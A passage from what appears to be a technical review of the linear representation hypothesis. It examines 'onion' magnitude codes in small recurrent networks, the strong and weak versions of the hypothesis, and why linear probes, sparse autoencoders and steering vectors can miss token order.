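The table applies the standard to the onion code in networks of size 64, the label "country" in the puzzle classifier, and the circle of weekdays.

| Evidence | Onion code | Puzzle classifier | Weekday circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear failure with a positive control | yes | yes | only for the day as a single number |
| Listed recodings fail | two failed, counts untested | partly tested | no, cosine and sine are readable |
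| Small decoder that generalises | yes, but it also reads the control networks | one squared projection works well | a linear decoder is enough |
| Intervention beats a control | 87% against 21%, with an imperfect control | not tested | swaps work within a fixed plane |
| Mechanism in the weights | gates observed, peeling not traced | not traced | addition traced, and it does not use the circle |
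| Predicted disappearance | absent without feedback, prediction not tested separately | not tested | not tested |

The weekday circle fails the second item, so evidence from later items can't make it a nonlinear encoding in the sense of the onion code. The puzzle classifier has an unusually clean positive control, because the same linear method recovered the seven other labels from the same hidden states. But nobody has shown that the later layers use the squared projection to compute "country", so the evidence so far is about what the state contains, not what the network uses.

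The onion code has the broadest support. The networks without feedback provide both a positive control and a case in which the code largely disappears. A further test could reduce the number of tokens from 30 to five. Giving each combination of token and position its own direction would then require only 45 directions, which fit into a state of 64 numbers. If a shortage of directions causes the onion code, the code should weaken or vanish with five tokens, even with feedback. If it remains, feedback alone may be enough to produce it.

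### Whether a list of failures can ever be enough

A long list of failed targets may still omit the right one. Before Nanda looked at individual neurons in OthelloGPT, a researcher could easily have left "mine" and "yours" off such a list. One could therefore object that nobody can ever establish that an encoding is nonlinear, because the claim covers infinitely many targets and experiments can test only a few.

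One impossibility argument can cover a whole class of target variables. In the onion toy model, the hidden states of the 512 nine-token lists that contain only *a* and *b* all lie on one line. If any nine yes-or-no variables together identify each list, every combination of answers must occur exactly once, so each variable is "yes" for 256 lists and "no" for the other 256. A linear probe can divide the line at only one point, and only a cut in the middle leaves 256 states on each side. A linear probe can therefore read at most one of the nine variables.

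There are 512 factorial (a 1,167-digit number) ways to restate the lists like this. The argument rules out all of them, including those that would not be admissible, without training a probe.

The argument requires the states to lie on a line, which is certain in the toy model but not in a trained network. If we found from the trained network's weights that every token enters the state along one fixed direction, with a scale that depends only on its position, we would know that the states lie on a line for all such lists, including untested ones. If different channels decayed at different rates, the states would spread out from the line and the argument would fail.

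It also applies only to yes-or-no variables. The discounted token count is a number with many possible values, and a linear probe reads it perfectly from the toy model's state. Researchers can therefore prove that no way of describing these lists with nine yes-or-no variables makes the toy model's code linear, but they can't extend the claim to every target. A claim that an encoding is nonlinear should name the class of targets it covers.

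## What the counterexamples mean for the linear representation hypothesis

Researchers may use the linear representation hypothesis to mean that neural networks represent every feature linearly, or only that they represent some features linearly. The onion code is important evidence against the first claim but has little bearing on the second.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

Lewis Smith distinguished strong and weak versions of the linear representation hypothesis in 2024, and Lee and colleagues state them as definitions. The strong hypothesis is that networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, while the weak hypothesis is that they represent some features this way.

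One genuine counterexample refutes the strong hypothesis, but the weak one requires only one linearly encoded feature. OthelloGPT's linear encoding of "mine" and "yours" meets that requirement, so the weak hypothesis is true however many counterexamples are found.

What counts as a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear direction" means. The weekday circle is enough if the hypothesis requires every feature to have one direction of its own. A more serious version requires only that features add and scale. Csordás and colleagues target this version, and the onion code is the leading candidate for a counterexample to it.

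The weak hypothesis is true but not very useful. A researcher who trains a linear probe needs to know that a particular feature is linear at a particular layer, and the linearity of other features elsewhere doesn't establish that. Lee and colleagues point out that even features with the same name can differ between studies. One study of "gender" turned words like "king" into "queen", while another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. Researchers also keep replacing the models they study, so evidence about an old model may not apply to the next one.

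Lee and colleagues doubt that the weak hypothesis deserves to be called a scientific hypothesis, because a defender can always say that a feature found to be nonlinear "wasn't one of the *some* features".

Changing the target variable can also rescue the strong hypothesis. A defender can say that the small recurrent networks have no feature "token at position 3" and that their real features are the discounted token counts, which may all be linear. If the counts are not linear either, the defender can say that the features are the hidden state's coordinates. The strong hypothesis can therefore be tested only once someone limits what may count as a feature.

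This defence is weak for the onion code. The network's task is to output the token at position 3, and an edit of the right size changes that token and no other, so it is hard to argue that the network doesn't use this feature. If a network's required outputs count as features, the onion toy model is a clear exception to the strong hypothesis, although its designers fixed the decay by hand. The trained networks of size 64 are very probably exceptions too.

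### A version that can fail

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to test one feature at a time, with the model, the place in it, the set of inputs and the allowed error all fixed in advance. They also separate two claims that researchers often run together:

- Formation: some linear map recovers the feature from the hidden state within the allowed error.
- Use: a specified change to the hidden state changes the output as a change in the feature should.

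Whether a linear probe can read a feature depends on choices fixed in advance, such as the set of inputs. In the toy model, the states for the lists *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* contain 1.4, 1, 0.4 and 0 units of *a*. The best linear probe for the second token gets three of the four lists right. If *ba* never occurred in the data, a probe with a threshold of 1.2 would identify the second token perfectly.

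Whether an encoding counts as linear also depends on the allowed error. An accuracy of 75% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so a researcher who asked only whether a linear probe beats chance would call the second token linear. Lee and colleagues describe similar published tests and object that rejecting a chance hypothesis gives little evidence about whether the linear hypothesis is true.

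A linear probe's ability to read a token can depend on where in the network, and at which step, it is applied. When the list ends, no linear probe can reliably read the third token from the toy model's state. Two output steps later, the model has subtracted the first two tokens, so the third is the largest one left and a linear probe can read it.

This fits the mathematical results on why linear codes arise. According to Lee and colleagues, several proofs show that the usual training objective and the softmax output encourage linear structure, but the proofs apply only to the last layer before the output. When a network repeats a list, the output layer has to read only the current token. Later tokens can be stored in any form that the network can decode before they are due.

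### The onion code under this definition

For the trained networks of size 64, the place is the hidden state at the end of the list, and the feature is the complete list of tokens. Suppose we allow an error of 5%, measured as the share of lists with at least one mistake. The linear probe made a mistake on about 99% of the lists, so the networks don't represent the list linearly in this sense.

Lee and colleagues define use only for a feature that has passed the first test, so it is harder to settle under their definition whether the network uses the list. But the success of the onion intervention is good evidence that it does. The definition would work better if it let researchers test use separately, since otherwise no nonlinear feature could count as used by a network.

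Discounted token counts, by contrast, pass both tests in the toy model, as long as the researcher replaces all 30 counts together.

| Network and feature | Linearly readable | Used by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, token at each position | first position only | yes, but the definition covers only the first position |
| Toy model, discounted counts | yes | yes, when all counts change together |
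| Trained network of size 64, complete list | no | probably, but outside the definition |
| Trained network of size 64, discounted counts | untested | untested |

The first two rows describe the same hidden states and differ only in the feature. Both conclusions about linearity are true, so the dependence on the feature doesn't make linearity subjective.

The definition still needs a limit on recodings, such as the four conditions proposed earlier. Otherwise a researcher could keep recoding the feature until one version passed and report only that result.

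### How serious a failure would be

The main published positions differ less on the evidence than on how much of interpretability depends on linearity. Csordás and colleagues object that the field is converging on tools that can find only linear solutions. They argue that researchers who want to certify a model as safe must not overlook a mechanism because it is nonlinear. They don't reject linear methods, which worked on their own larger networks.

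In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah went further, worrying that researchers would have to rethink how they understand a network's weights. In the toy model, for example, a ReLU neuron in a later layer could have a weight vector equal to the vector for token *a*. With a bias of zero, the neuron would be active whenever *a* is in the list, but with a bias of −0.8, it would be active only when *a* comes first, because all later occurrences together add up to less than 0.67. The weights are identical in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at them would say that the neuron detects *a* either way.

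Detecting *a* in second place is harder still. The count of *a* then lies between 0.4 and 0.67 if another token comes first, and between 1.4 and 1.67 if *a* also comes first. A network needs several neurons with different thresholds to detect these two ranges, whereas a single weight vector would be enough in a linear code with a direction for each position.

Olah described what would follow if linearity failed, without claiming that it had, and he wrote that imperfect theories can still be productive. An onion code in one small network reopens these questions for that network, but it doesn't invalidate an analysis of another network whose features do add and scale.

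Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis "a useful approximation that holds in some settings" rather than a universal law. This description fits the evidence best. But unless researchers can predict which settings those are, they can dismiss any counterexample as falling outside them, just as they can when the hypothesis is limited to "some features".

There has been a little progress on finding where the linear representation hypothesis holds. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Merullo and colleagues tested whether a linear map could take a language model's hidden state for a subject, such as a country, to its state for a related object, such as the capital. This worked for relations whose subjects and objects often appeared together in the training text, but failed for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. This is only a correlation, and nobody knows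 whether frequency is the cause. Still, a boundary of this kind would turn the hypothesis from a useful approximation into a testable claim.

Lee and colleagues list nearly 40 papers that use the linear representation hypothesis to justify their methods and only six that report counterexamples. If linearity fails for a feature in one of the papers that rely on the hypothesis, the measurements still stand as observations about the model, but the researchers lose their argument that a linear tool was the right one to use.

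### Whether small networks are a fair test

The onion result comes from tiny recurrent networks and may not apply to large language models. Linear methods failed completely only when the hidden state had 48 or 64 numbers, while the hidden states of large language models have thousands. Csordás and colleagues argue that the important factor is how much a network has to store relative to its size, and that large models also have too few dimensions for what they need to store.

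Another note by Olah in the same update supports this reply's premise. Anthropic had used a sparse autoencoder to find 13 million features in a version of Claude, including features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such things, so the model might have at least a hundred times as many features as Anthropic had found, or more than a billion.

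This estimate assumes that the model has a separate feature for everything it has learned. The model might instead identify a coffee shop by a combination of more general features. Barez and colleagues warn that superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, is still a hypothesis for large language models. Researchers often cite neurons that respond to several unrelated things as evidence for superposition, but such neurons can also appear when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

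Even if Olah's estimate is right, a large number of features isn't a strong reason to expect nonlinear codes. Garg and colleagues' upper bound on the number of neurons needed for linear reading grows with *k*² log *m*, where *m* is the number of features and *k* is the largest number active at once. If *k* stays the same, a hundredfold increase from 13 million features to 1.3 billion raises the bound by only about 28%.

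The autoencoder found the 13 million features as directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, or thousands of features per dimension. The networks of size 64 had only about four combinations of token and position per dimension, yet they learned the onion code. The ratio of features to dimensions therefore can't determine which of the two kinds of code a network learns. The control networks without feedback suggest the same.

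In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) provide newer evidence from large models. They assume that every hidden state is a positively weighted sum of a few directions from a fixed dictionary. They prove that, if the data are varied enough and the number of active features is well chosen, sparse autoencoders should recover more of this dictionary as their size increases, starting with the most common features. So a feature found by a small autoencoder should usually reappear in all the larger ones.

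They tested this on two models that turn a text into a single vector, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. In autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in all five larger autoencoders, the largest of which had 131,072 features. When they trained autoencoders on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the features matched between any two. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was usually zero and never more than 15%. Some broad features also disappeared as the autoencoders grew and returned at larger sizes, as the theory predicts.

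These results make it more likely that much of what large models store is a sum of stable directions. But they don't count against magnitude codes, because the toy onion model satisfies the same basic assumption. Its state is a sum of at most nine of 30 token vectors, with the discounted counts as positive weights. Peng and colleagues require only that some method can recover these weights, and the order of the tokens is still encoded in their sizes. Their definition of recovering a feature's activation considers only whether the feature is on or off, so it could miss a code that stores information in how active the feature is.

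Small size alone therefore doesn't make the onion result irrelevant, but a shortage of dimensions is weak grounds for expecting onion codes in language models. A better reason would be a task like the original one, in which a network has to hold many ordered items in one vector and gets each output back as input. Searches in larger models haven't yet tested such a case directly, so whether onion codes occur at that scale remains unknown.

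### What linear tools would miss

A plain sum of feature vectors has no order. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck, which would have the same sum. One solution they survey is to multiply each item by a matrix for its place before adding:

*h* = *Ax* + *By*

Here *x* is the vector for the first item and *y* is the vector for the second. If *A* and *B* are random rotations in a high-dimensional space, *Ax* and *Bx* are nearly perpendicular, so each item has a different direction in each place and linear tools can tell the places apart. The toy onion model is the special case where *A* leaves a vector unchanged and *B* multiplies it by 0.4. Each item then has the same direction in both places, and only its length differs.

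A linear probe on the toy model's state can identify the first token, and it can also tell whether *a* occurs anywhere in the list, since the count of *a* is then above zero. For a token in ninth place, however, the margin is so small that a little noise would hide it. A researcher who tried only a linear probe might wrongly conclude that the network had forgotten most of the list.

A sparse autoencoder might be more misleading, because it could seem to work very well. It could learn the 30 token vectors as its features, each with a clear meaning, and reconstruct every state exactly. But the lists *c*, *a* and *a*, *c* would activate the same two features. Only the strengths would differ, 1 and 0.4 in the first and 0.4 and 1 in the second, and a researcher might read these as how strongly each token is present.

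Researchers usually also limit how many features may be active at once. For a list of nine different tokens, an autoencoder limited to three active features could keep the first three tokens, lose the other six, and still account for 99.6% of the state's squared length.

With rotations instead of scales, Wattenberg and Viégas expect the autoencoder to find a separate copy of each feature for every position. They call these copies "echo" features. In the repeat task, this would mean 270 features for 30 tokens. So many features would be inconvenient, but they would show that there is something about position to explain, which the 30 features found for an onion code do not.

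Steering vectors work well on a magnitude code as long as their length is unchanged. To replace *a* with *d* in second place, a researcher can average the states of many lists with *d* there and subtract the average for lists with *a* there. If the other positions vary at random, the result is 0.4(*d* − *a*), which is exactly the right edit.

Doubling this steering vector makes it overwrite the third and fourth tokens too. When the doubled vector is added to the state for *c*, *a*, *c*, *b*, the state becomes 1.16*c* − 0.4*a* + 0.8*d* + 0.064*b*, and the toy model outputs *c*, *d*, *d*, *d*. This matters because researchers often try several strengths of a steering vector, expecting a longer one to have more of the same effect.

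Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies in which the best vector for predicting a model's behaviour differed from the best vector for controlling it. The second position in the toy model is an extreme case, because a vector can change the token there but no linear probe can reliably read it.

| Tool | Still works on the toy onion code | Misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | the first token, and whether a token occurs at all | the token at any later position |
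| Sparse autoencoder | which tokens occur, and their counts if it is accurate enough | the order, unless someone decodes the strengths |
| Steering vector | replacing a token at a known position | any use that treats length as intensity |

To apply the last row, researchers can multiply a feature's contribution by several factors and check whether the output changes in strength or in meaning. A change in meaning would suggest that length carries information other than strength, although an edit that pushes the state outside its normal range could also cause one.

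Csordás and colleagues also describe how a probe that can decode an onion code could be used to edit it. The probe splits the state into one feature for each position and a remainder, and a weighted sum of these gives back the original state. A researcher can then edit each position separately, as with a linear code. But this description is more complicated, because it requires a vector for every token, a rule for the scales and a trained probe, while a linear feature requires only one vector. Any token that the probe decodes incorrectly also causes an error in the reconstruction.
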